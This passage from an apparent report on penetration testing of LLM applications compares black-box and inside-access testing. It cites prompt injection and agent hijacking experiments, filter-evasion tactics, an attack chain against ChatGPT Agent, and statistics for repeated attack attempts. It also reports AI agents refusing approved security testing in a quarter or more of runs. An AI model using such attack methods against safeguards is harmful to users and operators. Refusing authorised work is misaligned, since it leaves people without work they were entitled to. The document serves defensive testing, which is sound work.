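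The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI found testing of the complete product especially useful, because it revealed configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. A skilled black-box tester might also have found some of those gaps, since they were in the complete product.

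Both accounts come from the developers, who chose what to report and had an interest in presenting the work as a success. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also says that non-public tools and safeguard details helped, but gives no figures. There was no comparison group, such as an equally skilled team with the same time but only ordinary access. The government testers were specialists who worked for months in frequent contact with the developers' engineers, so their expertise and time could account for some of the findings.

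### Whether seeing a model's reasoning helps

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports a controlled experiment on whether an automated attacker does better when it can read the defending model's reasoning. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools to complete a user's task. The attacker could insert text into the result of the last tool call. Its goal was to make the model call an unrelated tool with exactly the right arguments, for example, recording a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor.

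The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent wrote a text, tried it on the defending model, received a score and revised the text. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The researchers counted a scenario as resisted if none of the first 150 attempts succeeded. They disabled any defences outside the Gemini models, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

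The attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash for the comparison of visible and hidden reasoning. The last column comes from a separate test in which they ran on a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, with the reasoning hidden.

| Defending model | Resisted, reasoning visible | Resisted, reasoning hidden | Resisted, reasoning hidden, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 11% | 3% |
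| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92% | 100% | 87% |

Every model resisted fewer attacks when the attacker could read its reasoning, but two of the differences are only two points. The paper gives both 11% and 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash with hidden reasoning, apparently with the same attacker and settings, so gaps that small mean little. But the attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in eight of 100 scenarios when it could read the reasoning and in none when it couldn't, so a tester without access to the reasoning might have reported that the model was secure.

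The attacker's strength mattered more than whether it could see the model's reasoning. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, switching to the stronger attacker lowered resistance by 39 points, while making the reasoning visible lowered it by 12. Experience also had a large effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of the stronger attacker's attacks when the attacker began with no list of known strategies, but only 5% when the attacker could save each success and use it in later scenarios. A client with a limited budget would probably gain more from skilled testers with enough time than from showing the model's reasoning to weaker ones.

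Kurakin and colleagues compared visible and hidden reasoning with only one attacking model, and all four defending models were from the Gemini family. The benefit of seeing the reasoning may be larger or smaller for a human tester. The experiment also did not cover the reasoning of a separate monitor, which OpenAI shared with the UK institute. A monitor's reasoning might be more useful to a tester because it directly concerns what the safeguard checks for.

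### Rating what privileged testers find

One objection to this access is that testers may report flaws that no attacker would find, because real attackers cannot read a filter's scores or ask the client to stop banning their accounts. OpenAI says of its own work that the institute had resources real attackers would lack and found some failures that malicious users would be much less likely to encounter.

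The objection concerns how serious a finding is, which the tester can rate separately from how it was found. OpenAI did so for the attacks found late in the project. Universal attacks on the full system still existed, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. The company concluded that, through its monitoring, it would probably detect and eventually ban anyone else who tried. The effort required and the risk of detection made these flaws less urgent.

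For the advisory firm, a tester might use filter scores to find a false claim that gets past the filter and changes the assistant's advice. The tester should then switch every safeguard back on and repeat the attack without the scores, as an ordinary attacker would. The report can give the success rate under those conditions, how many failed attempts it took to develop the attack, how many alerts those attempts raised, and what an attacker would need to know. A claim that works nine times in ten and needs no inside knowledge is urgent however the tester found it. A claim that took 3,000 attempts, most of which raised alerts, is less urgent.

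Alerts reduce the risk only if someone acts on them. OpenAI can ban an account, but the advisory firm may have nobody who reads its filter's alerts. If so, the alerts should not lower the rating. The firm will also get no alerts from an attacker who can practise on another copy of the same filter.

A low rating can also become outdated. The weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in eight scenarios when it could see the reasoning, while the stronger attacker succeeded in 13 without seeing it. An outsider with a better model may be able to find next year a flaw that testers need inside access to find this year. The client should therefore fix the flaw if the repair takes little work, or at least test it again when stronger models become available.

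## Comparisons of what testers find with and without inside access

The government testers said inside access helped them, but no comparable team worked without it. Researchers have made fairer comparisons on ordinary software by applying different methods, or levels of access, to the same programs.

### Thirteen Android applications

In the most recent comparison, *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents attack 13 open-source Android applications, first as a malicious app on the victim's phone and then as a remote user with an ordinary account. One application has no server, so the agents attacked it only as a malicious app. At the lower level of access, an agent had only the packaged application that users install, which the researchers had obfuscated to make its code harder to read. At the higher level, it also had the source code. Each run lasted up to two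 hours and ended with the agent submitting one exploit, a program that carries out an attack.

The researchers replayed each exploit on a fresh copy of the application and used hidden checks to see whether it broke a security property, such as the rule that one user cannot read another's files. They also replayed the exploit on a copy with a known flaw repaired, and attributed the exploit to that flaw if it worked only on the unrepaired copy.

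In the table, a combination is one agent attacking one application in one role. The researchers ran each combination twice at each level of access.

| Measure | Packaged application only | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations in which at least one run broke a security property | 36 of 125 (28.8%) | 41 of 125 (32.8%) |
| As a malicious app | 26 of 65 | 27 of 65 |
| As a remote user | 10 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
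| Single runs that broke a security property | 61 of 250 | 63 of 250 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 12 | 17 |

The agents found ten of the vulnerabilities at both levels of access, seven only with source code and two only without it.

The success rate barely rose because it measures only whether an agent broke anything, and some applications were easy to break from the package alone. Every agent succeeded against wallabag, an application for saving articles, in both roles and at both levels of access, so source code could not improve that result. Three flaws, two in wallabag and one in Audiobookshelf, account for 57 of the 124 successful runs. If an agent exploited an easy flaw without the code and a more obscure one with it, its success rate would be the same at both levels, but the list of distinct vulnerabilities would be longer.

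An agent running on GPT-5.5 exploited a flaw in the Android app for Home Assistant, which controls devices in the home, when it had the source code. Without the code, it achieved nothing measurable against the app. The flaw was that the app accepted location reports from any other app on the phone. A malicious app could make the server register that the owner had come home, and some owners set their front door to unlock when they arrive. On Termux, the same agent succeeded only without the code.

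The number of distinct vulnerabilities is the more useful measure for a client who wants a list of things to fix, but it could change noticeably if the experiment were repeated. Of the seven flaws found only with source code, five were each found by just one agent. Agents with source code also had unrestricted internet access, which the others lacked. One of the seven flaws appears to be an ownCloud vulnerability that became public in 2023, and agents with source code looked up its advisory in four successful runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their figures do not measure a controlled causal effect.

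Refusals may have hidden some of the benefit of source code access. The two agents running on Anthropic's models refused part of the work in 25% and 42% of the runs with surviving transcripts, even though the researchers had the company's approval for security testing. Each had the same success rate with and without source code. The entire rise came from the other three agents, which showed no refusals and succeeded on 21 of 75 combinations without source code and 26 with it. But refusals were about equally common at both levels of access, so they alone do not explain why the rise was small.

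The agents without source code were also unusually well informed for outsiders. Anyone can take a packaged Android application apart and recover much of its logic, and the agents had tools for doing so. An outsider testing the advisory firm's assistant cannot do the same with its orchestration code, which runs on the firm's server. Source code might therefore add more to a test of that assistant than it did here, although this experiment cannot show how much.

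### Code review and outside scanning

Security researchers were comparing code review with outside testing before LLM applications existed. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner studied nine versions of the same small community website, each written by a professional team in 30 hours for a programming contest. Finifter spent about 26 hours in total reading their code, and confirmed each suspected flaw by exploiting it. The researchers also scanned the running websites with an automated tool, Burp Suite Professional, and checked its findings by hand.

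The two methods found 91 vulnerabilities in total. Finifter found 71 and the scanner found 39, including 19 that both found. Of those 19, 18 were on one team's website, which had no protection against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. On the other eight websites, both methods found just one of the 58 flaws.

| Type of flaw | Method that found more |
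|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting: the website saves the attacker's script and displays it later | Code review |
| Ways around login or permission checks | Code review |
| Reflected cross-site scripting: the website returns the script in its immediate response | Scanner |
| Database injection: a user's input changes a database query | Scanner |
| Application-wide faults in password storage, login sessions or protection against forged requests | Code review, which found all 16 |

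These results fit what each method can observe. An outsider usually cannot see how a website stores passwords, but a reviewer can read the function that stores them. A stored script may run on a different page from the one where the attacker entered it, so a scanner has more difficulty connecting the two. The advisory firm's nightly complaint summaries, which only staff can see, would pose the same difficulty.

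Finifter missed 20 of the scanner's findings. Eight were in framework code, which the review did not cover. In another eight cases, Finifter had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program but overlooked this one. The remaining four had no such counterpart, so Finifter may have lacked the knowledge to spot them. Access to code therefore does not guarantee that a reviewer will examine the right parts of it, or do so consistently.

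The study compared a person who had inside access with a tool that did not. A skilled person testing from outside might have found some of the permission flaws that the scanner missed, and an automated code scanner might have missed some that Finifter found. With only one reviewer and one tool, it is impossible to tell how much of the 71-to-39 difference came from access to the code. The small overlap is better evidence for using both methods, and Finifter and Wagner recommend adding an outside scan to any manual review because it costs relatively little.

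### Four methods on one medical records system

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, separated manual testing from automated tools more clearly. They applied four methods to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Only the automated code analysis used the source code. For the planned manual tests, people wrote test cases in advance from a security standard. In the exploratory tests, students on a graduate security course chose what to try as they went.

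| Method | Vulnerabilities | More severe | Found by no other method | Average found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual tests | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual tests | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated outside scanning | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Automated code analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Every method found flaws that the others missed. Code analysis found 823 vulnerabilities, and the three outside methods found only one of them.

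However, the total for code analysis overstates its advantage. The tools flagged 233 places in the code with weak protection against forged requests, and the researchers counted each as a separate, less severe vulnerability. An outside scanner reported the missing protection once. Among the more severe flaws, exploratory testers without source code found more than the code-analysis tools did. They did especially well on injection flaws, finding 119 of the 150 severe ones.

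The exploratory total combines reports from many students, so it does not show what one tester would find in a normal engagement. The human testers also worked without the source code. The results show that people working from outside can outperform tools that read code, but not how much better they would have done with the code.

### Comparisons by a company that sells code-based testing

More recent commercial comparisons have a similar problem. Aikido, which sells an AI testing tool that reads source code, sponsored a comparison of its tool with XBOW, which tests from outside. Doyensec, a security consultancy, ran both tools at the same $4,000 price on two open-source applications and checked the findings by hand. Aikido's tool found 49 vulnerabilities, nine of them high or critical, and XBOW found 31, five of them high or critical. Accounts differ on how many findings the tools shared,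 with one giving three in total and another, from Aikido, giving three on one application and four on the other.

Either figure is a very small overlap, consistent with the older studies. But the products differ in much more than access to code, and any two tools might produce rather different lists of findings. Running Aikido's tool on the same applications with and without their code would have been a better test of what access changes.

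Aikido's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI pentesting* reports that, across more than 1,000 AI penetration tests, white-box tests found seven times as many high and critical vulnerabilities as grey-box tests and needed about half as many agent launches per finding (15 instead of 31). Aikido has a commercial interest in code access. If the clients who shared their code had larger or less secure applications than those who did not, that would also explain part of the difference.

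### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for deeper access on more general grounds. An AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. These tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain. The auditor also cannot study components separately, and may learn too little about the cause of a failure to recommend a lasting repair.

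Like the audit scheme of Brundage and colleagues, the paper uses "white-box" for access to the model and "outside-the-box" for material such as code and documentation. A client who cannot hand over the model can therefore act only on the part of the paper's argument that concerns outside-the-box material.

| Advantage for the auditor | What it requires | Can an application's owner usually provide it? |
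|---|---|---|
| Calculating which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure | Gradients | No |
| Studying what the model represents internally | Weights and activations | No |
| Training the model further to reveal abilities that earlier training suppressed | Fine-tuning access | Only if the provider offers it |
| Testing filters and other components separately | Access to each component | Yes, for components the owner controls |
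| Tracing a failure to a design decision | Code, documentation and data | Yes, outside the model |
| Choosing tests that earlier evaluations missed | Evaluation records | Yes |

A large body of research on model attacks and model internals supports the first three rows. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that methods for interpreting model internals are still imperfect. They also describe attacks that researchers designed using an open model's internals and then used successfully against closed models. An application tester can sometimes try the same approach without access to internals from the client's model provider.

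The last three rows apply more directly to applications because they depend on materials that the client controls. But the paper supports these rows mainly with reasoning and examples, such as audits that found harmful material in published training data. It does not measure how many more application flaws an auditor finds with access to code and documents.

The objection that a finite set of tests cannot prove safety also applies to white-box assessments, because the code does not determine how the model will behave. This objection supports giving testers code and documents along with the running application, but not replacing tests of the application with a review of its files.

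### The missing comparison on LLM applications

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that gave comparable testers different levels of access to the same LLM application and then counted the distinct flaws they identified. The search was not exhaustive, and security companies may have unpublished results.

The *QueryIPI* experiment comes close to comparing what testers find with and without inside access, because it varied access to the system prompt. However, it measured the success of one kind of attack and did not count flaws. A 2025 review of prompt security, also titled *SoK*, separates black-box from white-box conditions by access to the model, so it does not address the value of seeing an application's code.

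Two other studies cover both kinds of testing but on different targets. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) describes an AI system that tests purpose-built challenges from outside and assesses separate open-source projects with access to their source code. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) had models judge individual functions in one test and attack five running web applications in another. The percentages from these two tests cannot show how much source code helps, because finding a flaw in a preselected function is a different task from finding one in a whole application.

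A direct study would need several LLM applications, each with the same model version, data and safeguards at every level of access. Testers who had already worked on an application from outside would remember it when they received the code, so each group should test each application only once. Three groups could rotate as follows.

| Testers | Application 1 | Application 2 | Application 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
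| Group A | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| Group B | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Group C | White-box | Black-box | Grey-box |

Each group of testers would work at all three access levels, and each application would receive black-box, grey-box and white-box tests. The researchers would assign testers to groups at random and give everyone the same number of hours, including time to read documents and code. A larger study could add the system prompt, tool schemas, code and traces separately, because a single grey-box condition would not show which material helped.

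When AI agents do the testing, they should run on the same model with the same budget at each level of access. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran one coding agent on 104 web security challenges, all without inside access. Its average success rate was 67.3% with GPT-5 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5, though the newer model also had a higher spending limit. Researchers who changed both the model and the access could easily mistake the model's effect for a benefit of source code.

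Repeated runs are also necessary. With GPT-5, the agent solved 70 challenges on each of two passes, but only 59 were the same. A single pass at each level of access could therefore produce different lists of findings even if access made no difference. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 28.8% to 32.8% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance threshold, would take about 2,100 independent attempts at each level. Zhang and colleagues had 125 combinations at each level, many of them involving the same applications. Comparing matched pairs could require fewer attempts.

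Testers should be able to report every flaw they find. Reviewers who do not know which access a tester had should confirm each finding, rate its severity and merge reports that need the same repair. Without merging, one missing check could appear as a single flaw in an outside report and as hundreds in a code review. The reviewers should also record false alarms, since a longer list does not help a client who spends most of their time dismissing mistakes.

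Planting some flaws would let the researchers count what each group missed. The rest of the assessment should be open-ended, because planted flaws cover only what the organisers thought to include. For each finding made with inside access, the researchers could ask an outside tester to reproduce it without the code, trying several times because the model's responses vary. This would distinguish flaws that outsiders could exploit but would struggle to find from flaws they could not exploit even after learning about them.

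## What happens when prompts or code are withheld

Without a direct comparison of access levels on LLM applications, a client deciding whether to release prompts and code has to consider how testers spend their time and what they can prove from their results. Many clients never decide this deliberately. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a guide for penetration testers from the security company NVISO, treats black-box testing as the default because it assumes that testers are outsiders who may not have the source code.

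### Ten days with and without the files

Suppose the advisory firm buys ten days of testing for its assistant. The table shows, in days, how two hypothetical teams of equal skill might divide that time. One team has only a customer account, and the other also has the system prompt, tool schemas, retrieval settings and orchestration code.

| Work | Account only | Account and internal material |
|---|---|---|
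| Reading the firm's material | 0 | 1.5 |
| Working out the assistant's tools, sources and rules | 3 | 0.5 |
| Recovering the system prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Running standard attacks | 2 | 0.5 |
| Testing particular rules, tools and code paths | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Confirming findings and looking for causes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Writing the report | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first team spends four days learning what the assistant consists of. At £1,000 a day, the firm pays £4,000 for a partial description of its own product. Jisc warns clients that in grey-box and black-box tests they pay testers "to discover information that you could have provided them". It also says that white-box testing is often more cost-effective per hour and that a black-box test may not be thorough in the time available. An earlier version of Jisc's page says that black-box testing costs "increase dramatically" because testers usually charge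 by the day. Jisc was writing about networks. Discovery may be slower with an LLM application because the model can describe tools and rules that do not exist, so the testers have to check each one it describes.

The first team also has only a day and a half for tests aimed at this assistant. It relies more on standard attacks, which require no knowledge of the application but are becoming less informative. In its July 2026 system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that its models have saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection. It warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. If the firm's assistant runs on such a model, two days of standard attacks may produce only refusals. These would be evidence about the model, which its provider has already tested, and would reveal little about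 the firm's own policy checks.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) measured how much difference tailored attacks can make. Staff from the US agency and British government testers attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplace. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The team then developed new attacks on some of the user tasks and tried them on others, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The experiment did not measure the value of inside access, since a patient outsider can also tailor attacks by watching how an application responds, although an outside team with a day and a half has little time to do so.

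A shallow test also produces findings that are hard to act on. Suppose the first team gets the assistant to place a £6,000 order, above the firm's £5,000 limit, once in 30 tries. The policy checks might not enforce the limit at all, might skip it when an order replaces a cancelled one, or might have timed out. The team can report only that the limit sometimes fails. The developers might then add a firmer sentence to the system prompt or block the wording the testers used, neither of which would fix the check. A team with the code could identify the faulty check and recommend a lasting repair. The developers could also trace the cause themselves, but only if the report gives the exact inputs and times and the firm still has the logs.

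An older InfoQ article on application security testing calls the black box "double-sided" because the tester does not understand the application's internals and the client learns little about how secure its software is.

More testing days would not remove every gap. Prutchi, then a consultant at the security company Bishop Fox, reviewed the 278 requirements in OWASP's standard for verifying web applications to see what access each one needs. Penetration testing can verify almost all requirements at the first of the standard's three levels. Verifying the second and third also requires documentation and access to infrastructure such as logging systems and server configuration.

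### What a clean result proves

Whether a report with no findings is good news depends partly on how many times the testers tried each attack. Clients often assume that it is. In *Pen Testing*, an article for the security company NCC Group, Scambray (2022) asks clients whose last two-week test found nothing whether they were happy or sad.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect another. The attack fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it succeed at least once is

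1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an attack works on 2% of tries, a team that tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once. The team would need 149 tries for a 95% chance.

| Success rate per try | Chance of seeing it in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 150 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 53% | 598 |

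The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate when every attempt has failed. After 60 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that many failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.05 gives p = 4.9%. For a large number of attempts n, the bound is close to 3/n. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

A success rate below the 5% bound can still be enough for an attacker. An attack that works 1% of the time would have a 55% chance of failing in all 60 tries, but an attacker who made 500 tries would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Attackers do not always have to make the tries themselves, since a false claim planted in one of the firm's brochures is tried again whenever a customer's question retrieves it.

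Retests have the same problem. The first team's over-limit order worked once in 30 tries. If that is the true rate and the developers' repair does nothing, another 30 tries will still all fail 36% of the time, and the firm may close the finding. Sending an over-limit order directly to the transaction service avoids this problem, because ordinary software usually treats the same request the same way each time.

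The bound applies only to the attack that the testers tried. In CAISI's experiment, more tries with the old attack would have given a more precise estimate of its 11% success rate, but would not have shown that a different attack would succeed 81% of the time. By the formula, 6,000 independent failures of one attack put its success rate below about 0.05%. But Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", says that 6,000 failed attempts against an AI assistant do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He advises against deploying a system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

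### When tries are not independent

Repeated tries often share a conversation (as in the TicketOracle tests), a wording or a target, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tries. For example, a team's 60 tries might consist of 12 wordings sent five times each. If the model always treats a given wording the same way, the team has only 12 independent results, and the upper bound on the share of such wordings that work is 22%, not 5%.

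Published tests show how far results can depart from the formula. Anthropic published the results in the first three rows of this table. In the first two, an automated attacker tried each scenario 200 times against Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off. The third row is from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The last row is from the CAISI experiments, in which testers repeated five attacks 25 times each. The fourth column shows what the formula predicts if every try is independent and has the same chance of success.

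| Test | Average success per try | Tries per target | Predicted share of targets broken | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The actual shares are lower because the successes are concentrated in a few targets. In the computer-use test, about 15 of the 2,800 tries succeeded, all in one scenario, where the attack worked about 8% of the time. The other 13 scenarios each withstood 200 tries. A tester who happened to choose one of those 13 would have found nothing and might have concluded that the model was safe in general. (The figures for Claude Opus 5 are from July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports similar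 or better results on every prompt injection evaluation it covers.)

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method for this problem. They studied jailbreaks, and let the chance of success vary between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which the researchers estimate from a limited number of tries at each request. After a large number of tries N, the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded at least once is approximately

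1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of unbroken requests therefore falls as a power of N, which is much slower than the exponential fall in the simple formula. For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of their simulations, the average success rate per try is 9%. After 100 tries, about a quarter of the requests would still be unbroken. If every request had the same 9% chance, practically none would be.

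A lower α means that extra tries help the attacker less, so an attack that is weaker on the first try can overtake a stronger one as the number of tries grows. In one test against GPT-4.1-mini, this had happened by the fifteenth try. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points. A tester can use this approach to estimate what a persistent attacker would achieve, but only for the same kind of attack on similar targets.

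A tester with a fixed budget who wants to know how widely an attack works should usually cover more scenarios and wordings instead of repeating a few of them many times. For example, in Anthropic's browser tests, professional testers wrote attacks for 129 simulated environments, with ten tries in each. None succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with the company's strongest safeguards on. Treating all 1,290 tries as independent would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.23% per try. Counting each environment once is safer, and gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar environments where an attack would succeed within ten tries.

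That result is stronger than most clean results because Anthropic chose environments in which the model always saw the attack, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. With the safeguards off, the attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. A client's black-box testers usually cannot confirm that the model saw their attacks or that any of those attacks would work without the safeguards.

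### Why clients withhold material

Many clients want a realistic test, which Scambray suggests is probably why most penetration tests have been black-box. But Scambray calls the belief that uninformed testing is superior probably the biggest misconception NCC Group encounters. (NCC Group sells both kinds of testing.) The case for realism has some merit. Anthropic says real attackers typically do not know the details of the deployment they target and risk detection if they make repeated attempts. But a ten-day limit is also unrealistic, since real attackers can take months. Giving testers the documents partly makes up for the time they lack. Some attackers, such as former employees or people who have found an old copy of the prompt, also start with inside knowledge. Testers can still allow for an outsider's disadvantages when they rate each finding.

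Other clients worry about their intellectual property. The advisory firm may have spent a year on the code that ranks funds, and its testers may work for a competitor next month. Companies with more valuable secrets have shared them. OpenAI did so with Britain's AI Security Institute, although a government body does not sell testing to competitors. The advisory firm can also share only what matters for security. Testers need to know who can alter the ranking code's inputs and what the application does with its output, but they may not need the formula.

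A tester could also leak the material, for example by losing a laptop or pasting code into an outside AI service. Foresite, a security company, argues that a client who trusts testers inside its production network can trust them with source code. This reasonably answers doubts about the testers' honesty, but not about how they store files. Withholding the code does not remove the risk of a leak, because even a black-box team ends up with a list of working attacks, which may be more useful to a criminal than the code. The client needs to control how testers handle sensitive material in any case, and can extend those controls to prompts and code.

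Under its contracts with suppliers, the firm may have no right to share the code of a tool that another company runs. But a contract that covers one supplier's component does not prevent the firm from sharing its own prompt, orchestration code and settings. Permission to test is separate and often easier to get. MHCLG, the UK's housing and local government ministry, tells its teams to notify service providers before a test, but says that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services mostly do not require customers to get advance permission to test their own applications.

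For new contracts, the firm can ask for access before it signs. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a model for such a clause, which Aerospace Corporation's *SA-11(3)* reproduces in guidance for space missions. Under this model, an independent party checks the developer's testing, and the buyer makes sure that this party has either enough information to do so or the authority to obtain it.

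Some clients expect a test with source code to cost more. NetSPI's *Why You Should Consider a Source Code Assisted Penetration Test* says the company charges nothing extra for one, but that is only one seller's pricing. Scambray notes that methods such as code review usually require more work from the client's own staff, who have to find the right files and answer questions. Reading a large codebase can also use up days that the testers need for running the application. These are much stronger reasons to withhold a million lines of code than to withhold a system prompt and ten tool schemas, which a tester can often read in a morning. A client with a small budget can provide the prompt, the schemas and only the code that handles money or permissions.

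Some clients withhold the prompt because they believe its secrecy protects the application. Hiding a prompt can slow attackers, as the coding-agent experiments showed, but hiding it from contracted testers adds no protection. If the testers fail to recover the prompt and find no other flaws, the client cannot tell whether its policy checks are sound or the testers didn't know what to try.

### When outside testing is the right choice

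Black-box testing is the natural way to answer questions about what outsiders could do. In a simulated attack, the client wants to know whether a particular kind of attacker could reach a stated goal in a given time. Testers with the source code would be simulating a different attacker, unless the client is worried about a disloyal employee.

Checks on detection also work better with uninformed testers. The advisory firm may want to know how many suspicious messages a customer can send before an alert appears, and whether anyone responds. A tester who has read the code might need three requests where an outsider would need 300, leaving much less suspicious activity to detect. The staff who handle alerts should not know about the test in advance. For an ordinary penetration test, however, Jisc recommends that the client disable intrusion detection or exempt the testers from it, so that it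 does not stop them from exploring a flaw fully. The client should normally test detection separately, because trying to find flaws and test detection at the same time may give poor results for both.

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. Foresite recommends giving penetration testers the source code because they have to work quickly, whereas bounty hunters have no deadline. A bounty can also attract people with many different skills. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes what a large group can do from outside. More than 400 participants, a more varied group than an ordinary engagement could pay for, made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were also likely to work on less resistant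 ones, but not the reverse.

Independent researchers have also found serious flaws in finished products:

- The security company Radware found one in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that could have exposed data from users' Gmail accounts. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the researchers saw no evidence that attackers had used it.
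- Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which could expose private information from users' stored memories.
- Zenity Labs found that an employee who clicked on a single link could cause OpenAI's Agent Builder to create an agent under an attacker's control. The agent would have the employee's access, with its approval steps switched off. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by June 2026, according to The Hacker News.

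These cases show that outsiders can find important flaws, but not how efficiently they do so. Nobody has published how many researchers examined the same products and found nothing, or how many hours they spent. ChatGPT also attracts far more attention than the advisory firm's assistant would, so if the firm opened a bounty, it might receive only a few reports, mostly about its website.

Some buyers, such as a university that subscribes to a hosted tutoring assistant, never receive the prompt or code and so cannot give them to testers. The university can still test, within the provider's terms, whether one student can see another's work and whether a planted document can change the advice students get. The results are useful, but they may soon be out of date if the provider changes the model or prompt. The university can also ask the provider for the findings of an assessment that included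 the code.

A developer that has the code can use both black-box tests and tests based on the code. NIST (2021) included both among the 11 techniques it recommended as a minimum for verifying software.

### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. Supporters and critics of inside access can both cite OpenAI's account of the test. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team begin to understand the system's architecture. The team later attacked the released version.

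VentureBeat reports that 16 security researchers with 40 hours of testing time had already found seven exploits in the product that each worked across many situations. CAISI still found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

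CAISI at first thought the product's security measures made the two traditional flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team got around those measures by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. The complete chain worked about 50% of the time. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report.

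Supporters of deeper access can point out that the team learned about the architecture before it attacked the released product. Someone who knows how the components fit together can more easily design an attack that joins several of them. The test also shows why the number of tries can be misleading. Once the team had built the chain, five independent tries had a 97% chance of at least one success. Before that, no number of repeats of a hijacking attack that did not use the two software flaws would have revealed the chain. A team with a fixed ten-day budget might well have stopped when the flaws appeared useless, and reported them as minor or not at all.

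However, the flaws were in the released product, and OpenAI does not say that CAISI received source code, system prompts or traces. Early access may have meant little more than using the product before the public could. If so, the test is better evidence that time and skill help testers than that internal files do. OpenAI credits the team's combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents, but does not say which part of the attack depended on knowledge of the architecture. No second team tried to find the same flaws without early access.

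Another outside company, the AI security vendor Aurascape, found a different flaw at about the same time. It reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it within two weeks. OpenAI could fix the flaws quickly partly because it had the code and engineers who knew it. A smaller client may also have to pay its testers to find the cause, and they will need the code to do so.

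## Agreeing access and stating it in the report

A client willing to share its prompts and code may still give testers very little, because nobody asks for them. The lists that testing firms publish for new clients mostly cover the size of the job.

### What guides and testing firms ask for

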